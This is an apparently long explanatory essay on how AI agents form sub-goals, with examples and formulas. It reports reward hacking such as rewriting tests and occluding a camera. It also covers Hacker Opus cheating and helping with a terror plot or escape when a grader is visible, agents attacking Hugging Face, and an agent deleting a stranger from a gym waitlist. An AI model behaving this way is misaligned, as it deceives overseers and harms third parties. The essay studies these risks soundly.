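Suppose that P is one half and that the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent would. If it does so on goals with 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. With 401 sub-goals, it is at most 0.05. So even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its world if it can manage long tasks.

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. Say a robot will push a sticky door 100 times, and researchers want to know how often the door opens. The robot can succeed in two ways: it can press a red button first, and then the door must open at most r times, or it can press a blue button first, and then the door must open more than r times. When r is small, blue is the better bet. As the researchers raise r, a competent robot eventually switches to red, and if it switches at around 70, the door opens about 70 per cent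 of the time. A robot that didn't know how often the door opens could not keep picking the right button. The researchers need only a small set of such choices for each probability, far fewer than all the goals the theorem covers.

The researchers also tested the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more training, the agents could handle longer goals, and the researchers recovered more accurate models of the environment from them. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem does not cover.

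However, an agent can be perfect at every goal it must achieve with its very next action, and its choices still put no useful limits on the probabilities. It needs to know which action is best, but not how well that action works. Brooks's idea therefore still holds for immediate goals, but it fails for long sequences of sub-goals if the theorem's assumptions are true.

Some of those assumptions are unnecessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. For agents that don't act at random, goals with two alternatives are enough to recover the world model.

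But the goals in this newer proof can require little planning. They have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually get back to the door. It compares the odds of two bets at the start, presses a button, and can then wander without any further reasoning. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might be false if speed counted. A robot that sees only part of its world may even achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals depend on what happens, not on what the robot observes.

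The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and even a rule for choosing actions can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues mean that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. They say explicitly that they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan. A vast collection of habits that happened to handle every goal would also satisfy the theorem.

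The theorem also isn't about motives. The researchers supply every goal, and they must know the goal to infer anything from the agent's choices. An agent could pass all their tests and have no goal when nobody gives it one. So general competence at long tasks requires the information that instrumental reasoning would use, but we can find out whether a particular system reasons with that information only by examining the system more closely.

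### Dividing the work among services

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that general competence does not require a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and that together could do anything a superintelligent agent could. The services need not cooperate. A client can have one propose a plan and another criticize it, and Drexler considers this rivalry an advantage.

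The woman with the crashing program could use one service to find the bug, another to write the fix and a third to draft a polite explanation, then decide herself what to send to the maintainer. Someone still sets sub-goals, so Drexler's proposal doesn't contradict the claim that hard problems require them. But no service has the maintainer's approval as its goal, so none has a reason to look for his weak points.

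The drawback is that the woman has to combine the services' work herself, which Yudkowsky considers the critical part. She may get tired of this and ask a fourth service to manage the other three until the project accepts the fix. That would recreate the original agent. Arbital describes a similar problem with oracles, which are systems meant only to answer questions. Many proposals for using oracles involve asking for a plan that people then carry out, so the system still does the means-end reasoning.

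A collection of services might also become an agent without anyone intending it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that corporations and states can be agents even though their members disagree. Some collections of services might also qualify, though many surely would not. Drexler seems right that general competence does not require a single agent. In practice, though, people may not keep that competence divided among services, since the language-model agents of 2026 suggest that many customers would rather not combine the services themselves.

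### Planning when asked

The ability to plan when asked is different from always pursuing a goal, and the arguments that instrumental reasoning is central to general intelligence are almost entirely about the ability. A chess program, for example, plans very well once somebody starts a game but does nothing between games. tailcalled expects capable systems to be good at getting power, but we can infer little from that about when they will seek it. The agents that Legg and Hutter score do pursue reward constantly, but that is how the test works, just as a chess tournament measures people only while they are trying to win.

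Arbital offers one reason to think that the ability to reason instrumentally might come with the pursuit of goals. Strong selection for reproduction eventually produced humans, who pursue goals, even though natural selection has none itself. Training a machine hard enough for any result might likewise produce something inside it that reasons towards goals. Arbital presents this as a worry, not a prediction, and the only precedent took billions of years.

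A system that plans only when asked would be safer in some respects, because it would have no reason to gather money or avoid being switched off between tasks. During a task, however, it has a goal like any other agent, and the agent that threatened the maintainer needed nothing more than that. The difference also shrinks as tasks get longer. If somebody asks such a system to keep a business profitable, the task has no natural end, so the system will always be pursuing a goal.

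## How AI systems come to form sub-goals

A language model by itself only continues the text it is given, so it cannot install software or write to a maintainer. Developers make it into an agent by placing it inside an ordinary program, called the harness, which carries out the actions that the model writes down. Unlike the General Problem Solver, whose designers wrote a procedure for making sub-goals, a language model gets its sub-goals partly from the plans it writes as it works and partly from its training.

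### The agent loop

When the woman with the crashing program asks for a fix, roughly the following happens.

1. The harness gives the model a text containing her request and a description of the available tools, such as a command line.
2. The model writes a plan: reproduce the crash, find the cause, write a fix, run the tests, submit the change.
3. The model writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format. The harness recognises the format and runs the command.
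4. The harness adds the result to the text. It might be an error message about a missing package.
5. The model continues the longer text. It may revise the plan, in this case by installing the package first, and then it writes the next tool call.

The last three steps repeat until the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit and stops it.

Each item in the plan is a sub-goal in plain English, and new ones appear whenever something goes wrong. If installing the package requires a password, getting the password becomes a sub-goal, and the woman may never find out. GPS also turned unmet preconditions into sub-goals, but it could choose only from the operators in its table, whereas a language model can propose anything that people have written about.

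The text is also the agent's working memory. At step forty, the model's only information about step three is whatever remains in the text. On long tasks the text can grow longer than the model can process, and many harnesses then replace the older parts with a summary. If the summary keeps "get the maintainer's approval" but drops the reason for it, the agent still has the sub-goal but can't tell when it has become pointless. An agent that uses options can abandon one when continuing is worth less than choosing again. This loop calculates neither value, so the model has to detect from the text that the situation has changed.

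The written plan influences what the agent does next because the model reads it at every step. But the plan is an incomplete guide to the agent's behaviour, since the model may also respond to things it never writes down.

### How long a task agents can finish

An agent that makes a fatal mistake at one step in a hundred has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If it makes one in two hundred, it has an even chance of getting through 138. Small gains in reliability per step therefore let an agent finish much longer tasks. An agent gains even more if it can notice a mistake and make repairing it a sub-goal, because the mistake is then no longer fatal.

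METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. An agent's "time horizon" is the time skilled people need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's update of May 2026, puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

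That figure is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for a newer OpenAI model as not robust. The hours measure how long a person would need, and the agent may take much less time. Succeeding half the time would not be good enough for most jobs. The tasks also come mostly from software and related fields, where a program can check the result, so we can infer little from a 16-hour horizon about how well an agent would persuade a reluctant maintainer.

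### What a high score strengthens

Language models first learn from human writing, which is full of plans, from recipes to repair manuals. A model trained only on this text can already list sensible sub-goals because the plans contain them. Companies then train the model with reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can grade, such as repairing code until it passes a set of tests. When the grade depends only on the outcome, any method that achieves it earns the same grade.

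Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the step that the model takes at time t, and h<sub>t</sub> the text in front of it at that moment. After an attempt with T steps and a score of R, the simplest form of this training changes the model by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi_{\theta}(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the model gives to a step, b is the average score of recent attempts, and α is a small number that sets the size of the change. The term after the sum sign is the direction in which to change θ to make the step a<sub>t</sub> more likely. The factor R − b is the same for every step, so if the attempt scored above average, training makes every step in it more likely, including steps that did nothing or that nobody wanted.

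Over many attempts, a habit that makes no difference to the score turns up about as often in the good ones as in the bad ones, so on average training makes it neither more nor less common. Reproducing a bug before trying to fix it turns up more often in good attempts, so training strengthens that habit. Agents can learn to set useful sub-goals this way without anyone teaching them which ones are useful.

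They can learn to cheat in the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent tries to repair the program in 95 per cent of its attempts and succeeds in 30 per cent of those. In the other 5 per cent it rewrites the tests so that they cannot fail, which earns full marks nine times out of ten. If training consists of imitating the successful attempts, a share p of attempts that rewrite the tests becomes

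$$p'=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.3\,(1-p)}$$

in the next round. The share grows from 5 per cent to 14 per cent after one round and to 81 per cent after four. In practice the agent would also get better at repairing programs, and if its repairs came to succeed more than nine times in ten, the trend would reverse. So training is most likely to strengthen cheating on tasks that the agent can't do honestly.

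Real training is much messier than this calculation, and arguments about it have so far been mostly qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that favour unwanted traits.

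In December 2016, OpenAI's post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a case of misdirected training, in which an agent put collecting reward signals above other measures of success. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment in which people rated how well a simulated claw grasped a ball. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to grasp the ball without doing so, and the raters gave it high scores. Training strengthened movements that led to high ratings, including this one. The agent need not have had any notion of a person watching, so this was not necessarily deception.

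Penalising unwanted behaviour helps only if supervisors notice it. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising obvious cheating can leave subtle cheating as the more highly rewarded option. They cite a precursor to this problem, an experiment in which digital organisms (small programs that evolve) came to detect when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped the unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

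### Whether models pursue the score itself

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using scores based on people's judgments. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public talks. According to the summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that published the talks, he argues that current training methods produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

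Saying that a model "wants" a high score could mean two things. The model may have learned many tricks that used to earn high scores, and use each one in situations like those where it learned it. Or it may work out what the grader will reward in a situation it has never met, and then do that. Only the second kind of model has the score as a goal, from which it could derive new sub-goals. The formula above strengthens whatever produced the successful steps, so it does not determine which kind of model results.

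*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes some evidence from an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. In August 2026 they trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly. The resulting model, Hacker Opus, cheated on tests in dozens of ways. It also hacked when the researchers replicated the conditions that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

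Outside such tests, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

This partly supports Christiano, because the model answered the same request differently depending on whether a score was available, which a collection of coding tricks would not explain. But a model that cared about scores above everything else might seek out graders or try to control its own grading, and Hacker Opus ignored scores when nobody mentioned them. Astral Codex Ten compares it to a model with a separate personality for graded tasks. The result also differs from a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it started giving immoral advice on many subjects.

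If an AI system seeks high scores only on graded tasks, how much this matters depends on how many other tasks resemble them. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano said today's small harms could become irreversible if developers trained very powerful systems on "a broader distribution of tasks". An agent trained on graded tasks in law, sales and politics might treat much of ordinary work as a test.

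The attack on Hugging Face itself is harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's *The Huggingface Incident* describes it as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. METR, which investigated in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Both accounts connect the attack to the score. But the agents were taking a hacking test, which suggests hacking as a method, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. An agent that took its instructions too literally might also have gone looking for the answers. During a test, doing the task and getting the score usually require the same actions, so behaviour alone often can't show which one the agent is after.

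### Looking for plans inside the model

An agent's written plan may differ from what goes on inside the model, so researchers also examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Ngo and colleagues write that, to show that a system plans towards its own goals, researchers would need to find that it represents outcomes it could influence, predicts which actions would lead to them, and consistently uses this information to choose actions that lead to certain outcomes. In 2024, they considered it an open question how far existing systems do this.

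Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a small but clear case of a model forming a sub-goal in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse. The first line of one couplet ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The final word was thus a kind of sub-goal that the model chose in advance and then wrote toward. The plan covers only one line, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model also plans internally for tasks that take hours.

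In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, as an agent that had to cross a grid. They gave the agent a text map of the whole grid, and it chose one move at a time: up, down, left or right. The grids measured 7 to 15 squares along each side and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. The agent always chose the best available move on open floors, but did so only two thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the agent was not relying on a familiar layout.

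In one version, a locked door blocks the way and the agent must fetch a key first. The agent reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. But the instructions had explained what the key and the door were, so the experiment shows that the agent can use a means described to it, which is easier than discovering one.

The researchers then examined the model's activations as it worked on plain grids without keys, and found that they contained an approximate map of the grid. They trained a separate small network, called a probe, to tell from the activations what was on each square. It was right for about 70 per cent of squares. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off, but it was much worse at finding walls.

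On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were the best ones according to this map. Its moves matched the real grid slightly better, which weakens the evidence that the agent steers by the map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been right on the decoded map. The researchers infer that many of the agent's mistakes came from a poor picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, though, because the agent has only four possible moves.

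Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the model had reasoned about its move, the best version got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get five right about once in a thousand attempts, but it is a weak baseline. A route often continues in one direction for several squares, so a probe that detected only the general direction would easily do better than chance. After the model had reasoned, the same kind of probe got the first move right 66 per cent of the time but did worse on sequences of five moves or more. Perhaps reasoning focuses the model on its next action at the expense of the longer plan.

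The grid study lacks the kind of evidence that makes the rhyme study convincing. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to see whether the agent would move differently. It did so only when they altered every layer of the network at once. Altering a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The probes show that information about the route is present, but not that the agent uses it. Similarly, the theorem that competent agents contain a model of their world doesn't show that they use the model. The researchers also didn't look for the key in the activations, so we don't know whether the agent represented fetching it as a step towards the door.

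### Keys that open nothing

An agent should drop a sub-goal when it no longer serves the goal. In another version of the grid, Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. It nearly always reached the goal.

The researchers also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and put a useless key on one of them. The agent could see that the grid had no door, but it still picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent on the same grids without it, but with about a hundred runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games, and that this association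 competed with the instructions.

An older experiment produced a much stronger effect. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a simple game that rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Chests were plentiful during training and keys were scarce, so collecting another key was always useful. The researchers then reversed the proportions. As Ngo and colleagues recount, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys, even though there were too few chests to use most of them. Collecting keys had started as a means of opening chests but came to work like an end in itself, much as curiosity did in humans.

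The agent was still competent, but it pursued the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from incompetence in a new situation. Better planning would cure incompetence, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal worse, for example by helping the agent in the chest game find more keys.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the case has much to do with modern systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that a simple agent with narrow training may come to value keys for their own sake. But he thinks a model trained on text about nearly every subject is unlikely to, because it can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, the model rejected it as inefficient because the game gives points only for opening chests.

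A model's statements about a strategy are evidence of its understanding, but the grid study suggests that its behaviour can depart from that understanding. GPT-OSS-20B is also a broadly trained language model, and a useless key still drew it off course. Its broad training may even have caused the problem, because only a system that has read about games would associate keys with progress. But the effect was mild, and the agent did not abandon its goal to hoard keys. Thorstad says that no case so far of a system learning the wrong goal from its training comes close to the catastrophic behaviour that some people fear.

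Sub-goals that outlive their purpose could also be more general than getting keys. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, argues that training on task success would instil goals at several levels, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The system would aim to complete the task in front of it, to act in ways that had helped it succeed before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general. The last two aims begin as means, but if seeking more access or computing power led to high scores on enough training tasks, an agent might keep doing so on tasks where it brings no benefit.

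### Seeking power without a workable plan

Most arguments about power-seeking AI are based on the assumption that a system would seek power sensibly, because power would help it reach its goal, and would act when it had a reasonable chance of success. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, a LessWrong post of 24 November, argues that this leaves out a danger that may arrive earlier.

He thinks a model could come to seek power for its own sake. Reinforcement learning could cause this by the route just described. So could what he calls persona selection, in which a model learns from human writing to imitate many characters, and training may bring out one that likes to be in charge.

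Taylor combines this with the uneven abilities of present systems. They are very good at self-contained tasks whose results a program can check, such as breaking into a computer, but much worse at judging whether an action would advance a larger plan. These abilities need not improve together, because a break-in is far easier to grade than a strategy. A model could therefore carry out a dangerous step with great skill even if the plan it served had no chance of working.

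This limits the argument that an agent which reasons correctly will seldom find it worthwhile to harm people. The argument may be sound for agents that weigh their chances well, but the agent Taylor describes does not. It would be skilled enough to carry out a harmful plan but would not have considered whether it could get away with it.

Taylor supports his case with three scenarios, not observed incidents. It requires both a tendency strong enough to lead to action and a model whose judgment is too poor to see that the action is futile. Neither the grid study nor Hacker Opus shows an agent seeking power for its own sake. The useless key does show, on a very small scale, that an agent can pursue something that usually helps even when it plainly doesn't. Pursuing a key wastes a few moves, but an agent that took over a company's computers could do a great deal of harm before its plan failed.

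## How a useful sub-goal becomes a harmful one

Much of the danger in instrumental reasoning arises when an agent chooses among several ways past an obstacle. The agent may rank its options by a measure that leaves out the harm they do or gives it too little weight, and it can then pick a plan that nobody wanted even though it reasoned correctly at every step.

### A price for harm

Suppose the agent that has to get a fix into a public project has thought of three plans. It could answer the maintainer's objections and wait for his decision. It could play down a flaw that it knows the fix has. Or it could invent supporters, by opening accounts under false names to ask for the fix. The agent scores each plan by

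$$\text{score}=p-\lambda h$$

where p is the chance that the maintainer accepts the fix, h is the harm the plan does to other people, and λ (lambda) is the weight the agent gives to harm. The weight works like a price. At λ = 0.01, the agent will give up one percentage point of its chance of success to avoid one unit of harm. The numbers below are purely illustrative, and bold type marks the winning plan for each weight.

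| Plan | p | h | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the maintainer and wait | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| Play down a known flaw | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | **0.83** | 0.65 |
| Invent supporters | 0.95 | 10 | **0.95** | **0.85** | 0.75 | −1.05 |

When λ, the weight on harm, is 0, the agent invents supporters. At λ = 0.01 it still does, because 10 units of harm lower the plan's score by only 0.10, and the plan had led honest work by 0.25. At λ = 0.02, it stops inventing supporters but plays down the flaw instead. Of these four weights, only 0.2 makes it wait for the maintainer's decision.

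The agent's choice changes at a weight of about 0.011 and again at 0.15. Across the wide range between those weights, it rejects the worst plan but still misleads the maintainer. Someone who tested the agent in this range by looking for fake accounts would find none and might conclude that it was honest.

A weight that is high enough for one task may be too low for another. If the maintainer has good reasons to refuse, so that honest work has only a 10 per cent chance of success, the agent with λ = 0.2 plays down the flaw, because doing so scores 0.65 and honest work scores 0.10. The weight would have to exceed 0.75 to prevent this. The harm h is also only the agent's own estimate. If the agent underestimates every harm tenfold, a weight of 0.2 has the same effect as 0.02 would with accurate estimates.

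Language models probably don't calculate scores like these. But an agent that is honest except when honesty would set back its other goals too much behaves as though it had some λ.

### Looking at more plans

An agent can't choose a plan that it hasn't thought of. Suppose that one candidate plan in 1,000 is harmful and scores higher than every harmless plan, and that the agent draws its candidates at random. If it considers n plans, the chance that it comes across at least one of the harmful ones is

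$$1-0.999^{n}$$

The chance that the agent finds a harmful plan is about 1 per cent if it considers 10 plans, 10 per cent if it considers 100 and 63 per cent if it considers 1,000. It picks a harmful plan whenever it finds one. Its objective is the same in all three cases, and only the number of plans it considers changes.

Many small searches add up in the same way. If one plan in a thousand is harmful and a thousand agents consider ten plans each, about ten agents will find a harmful plan, even though any one agent looks safe 99 per cent of the time.

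All this is true only if the harmful plans score higher. If harm made no difference to the score, the best of 1,000 candidates would be harmful one time in 1,000, the same as if the agent had considered a single plan, and a wider search would add no danger. Drawing plans at random is also a simplification, because a language model mostly proposes the sort of plan that people write about. A harmful plan could be its first idea or might never come up.

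Counting harm against a plan is a weaker safeguard the more plans an agent considers. Among a great many plans, the agent will underestimate the harm of some and score them too highly. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it will tend to pick one whose harm it has underestimated.

### What the objective leaves out

Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result.

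The software fix shows how this can happen without any wish to go to extremes. Suppose the agent can send the maintainer polite reminders, and each one removes a tenth of the remaining chance that he refuses. If that chance starts at 30 per cent, the fiftieth reminder improves the odds by less than a fiftieth of a percentage point. The agent sends it anyway, because the maintainer's time isn't part of its objective and so the reminder costs nothing. If each reminder cost 0.01, the agent would stop after eleven. (A real maintainer would lose patience, and an agent that predicted this would stop for that reason, but only because his patience affects the outcome.)

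Thorstad quotes Russell's best-known illustration, from *Human Compatible*, in order to dispute it. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of the disease every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of compounds that might work. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on everyone at once, which is the fastest way to find a cure. People wanted a cure for the sake of their health, but the objective they gave the system was only to find one quickly.

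Much simpler systems have already done this on a small scale. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, recount an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead. In the boat-racing game behind OpenAI's 2016 post on faulty rewards, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, which the developers meant as steps towards finishing. It circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, because the developers had rewarded this sub-goal and left finishing the race out of the reward.

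Russell qualified his claim with "often", and *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines when the claim is true. In its example, an AI can make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 30 with new inventions, 10,000 if it dominates the industry, and 10<sup>60</sup> if it takes over the world and turns the universe into a widget factory. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has an obvious reason to take over, but one that wants exactly 15 seems to have none, since it can make them by working efficiently.

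However, production goes up and down by chance. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the AI lose points according to the square of its distance from 15. Its expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-(v-15)^2\right]=-\operatorname{Var}(v)-\left(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\right)^2$$

Efficient work brings the last term to zero by getting the average right, but it leaves the variance, which measures how widely production scatters around that average. A factory that makes 13 widgets half the time and 17 the other half still scores −4. Even a modest target therefore gives the AI a reason to seek control, because it can raise its score by building spare capacity and taking over its suppliers. It could go on to remove anyone who might interfere.

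A limited target does make the reason to take control much weaker, though. The AI with a target of 15 can gain at most 4 points by controlling everything, whereas the AI that wants as many widgets as possible could gain nearly 10<sup>60</sup>. Even a small weight on harm would outweigh 4 points.

Thorstad names the two flaws that would make such an agent catastrophic. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives far too little weight to people losing control over their future, so λ in the formula above is much too small. In "rapid swamping", it values success so highly that an achievable amount outweighs that loss. The agent with the software fix is safe from rapid swamping because p can't exceed 1, whereas a score that counts widgets has no upper limit. With λ = 0.2, the agent with the fix would never accept more than 5 units of harm.

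Thorstad accepts that real systems will have somewhat wrong objectives, but says a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would hardly be a threat. He thinks those who predict catastrophe still have to show that the errors will be large enough to cause one. This is a fair answer to the cancer story, but it is less reassuring for the maintainer, because a slightly low λ is enough to make an agent mislead him.

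### A stranger's place in a gym class

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a small case of this kind. A man it called Andrew found booking gym classes a chore and handed the job to OpenClaw, an agent program that works with whichever language model its user chooses. As Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* retells the story, the agent discovered that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, and he asked whether there was a way to move up. The agent told him that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked it to put that person back, but it said it could not.

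Removing people ahead of Andrew on the list was an effective way to move him up. He hadn't mentioned them, presumably because it didn't occur to him that he needed to. The Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency points out in a notice (ASD, 2026) that he had not explicitly approved the removal. It treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

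A thorough maximiser, however, would have removed all three people keeping Andrew from the top, whereas the agent removed only one and told Andrew about it. It may have given some weight to the others' interests, or it may have been waiting for his reply.

Reports differ about the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) and Tom's Hardware report that the agent canceled the stranger's place after Andrew asked to move up. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the agent did so before he asked, while testing what it could do. If so, its sub-goal was to learn about the booking system, and moving Andrew up was a side effect. In both accounts, the agent acted without considering the stranger's interests.

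The case is more useful as an illustration than as proof that agents behave this way, because there is little first-hand evidence. ASD based its notice on ABC's report, which relied on Andrew's account and the agent's messages. The blog post in which the user described the episode is no longer online.

In the gym case, the agent took a step that nobody had listed, and what sets the case apart is that this step took something from somebody else. People delegate tasks so that they don't have to list every step, and a user is glad when an agent installs a missing package to reproduce a crash. In PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, which also mentions the gym, Russell says that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions don't explicitly outline. As a definition, this would be too broad, because it would also cover installing the package.

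### Understanding what people meant

Almost any adult would have known that Andrew was not asking for a stranger to be removed, and current language models usually interpret such requests correctly too. Several philosophers argue that this makes stories like the cancer cure out of date, because an intelligent system would understand what people meant.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for language agents, in which a language model works with files of ordinary sentences that serve as its beliefs, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, for example, each inhabitant starts with a written life story, and the program adds its experiences to a record. The model uses important memories from that record to plan the inhabitant's next day, and can revise the plan as things happen. Because the goals and plans are in plain language, nobody has to turn "stack the bricks" into a formula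 about heights, and people can read the plans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates imply a chance of about 10 per cent that artificial general intelligence, once it exists, would permanently take control from humanity with catastrophic results. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower such estimates roughly tenfold.

Thorstad builds on their argument. He says the cancer story would be plausible if developers had to give a system its goal as a crude formula, but sees no reason to expect that a superintelligent system would need one. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours. It answered no, explaining that its goal would be to save lives, which his instruction had not mentioned, and that it did not want to cause unnecessary harm.

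The reply is stronger than it may seem, because a language model interprets a request using everything it has learned about why people make such requests. Unlike the Lego agent, it has no separate formula that mentions cancer but leaves out health.

But training also influences what the model does, and in training the developers do use scores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves mention that InstructGPT, a language model trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, interpreted a question about stealing correctly and explained how to steal without getting caught. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also expect language agents to distinguish reliably between ends and means, but a language model collected useless keys in the grid experiments, which is some evidence against this.

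Ma reports that Hinton gave the example of an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide. He said a moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people want less carbon dioxide so that they can live in a better world.

An agent can realise this without caring about it. Hinton said that a more intelligent AI might make us safer if its main concern were our well-being, but that at present "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". An idealised agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of U. Better understanding improves its predictions of each plan's results, but it doesn't change U. If U measures only carbon dioxide, knowing that people would object to being removed only helps the agent anticipate resistance and perhaps hide the plan. If U measures how well the agent does what people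 meant, the same knowledge leads it to reject the plan.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether training gives a system an objective that includes what people meant. Thorstad, like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, has good grounds for saying that advanced systems will know what people meant. Hinton's remark about the main concern of present systems is a claim about their motives, which also needs evidence. The answer matters as systems improve, because greater intelligence should cure failures of understanding but could make an agent more dangerous if it understands what people meant and doesn't care.

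### Telling the two apart

Understanding is easier to test. Researchers can describe a task and several plans, ask the agent which plans the user would accept, and compare its answers with what users say. Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o was a test of this sort, and the model passed. However, the model was not trying to find a cure and could not give anyone tumours, so it gave up nothing by refusing.

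Tom's Hardware reports that after Andrew asked the gym agent to put the stranger back, it apologised, told him "I should have been more careful" and promised to leave other people's places alone. The apology suggests that the agent could recognise its mistake once somebody objected, but it may not have foreseen the objection.

To find out what motivates an agent, researchers have to watch it act when the unwanted plan would work better. They could keep the task and the scoring the same and change only what the user evidently wants. In one version, the woman with the crashing program might mention that the maintainer is a friend who is having a hard year. In another, she might say that he likes to be reminded. An agent that cares about her wishes should send fewer reminders in the first version. Researchers could also keep her wishes the same and gradually increase the reward for ignoring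 them. If the agent starts to ignore them at some point, that point gives a rough estimate of its λ.

The experiment with Hacker Opus, the version of Claude that helped with a terrorist plot only when it expected a grade, comes close to this last test. Whether or not it expected a grade, the model presumably understood equally well that the plot would kill people. Anthropic's researchers chose its training to encourage bad behaviour, so the result is poor evidence about how ordinary models behave. But it means that a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still do the wrong thing for a score.

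## Why different goals lead to the same sub-goals

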